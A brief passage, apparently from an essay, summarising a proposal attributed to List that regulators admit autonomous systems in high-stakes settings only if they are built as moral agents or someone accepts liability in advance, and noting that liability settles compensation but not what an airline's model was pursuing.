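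List recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone else has accepted liability in advance. At present, it is much easier to check that someone has accepted liability. An injured passenger would then know whom to ask for compensation, but the airline would still have to work out what its model was pursuing in order to prevent the injury.
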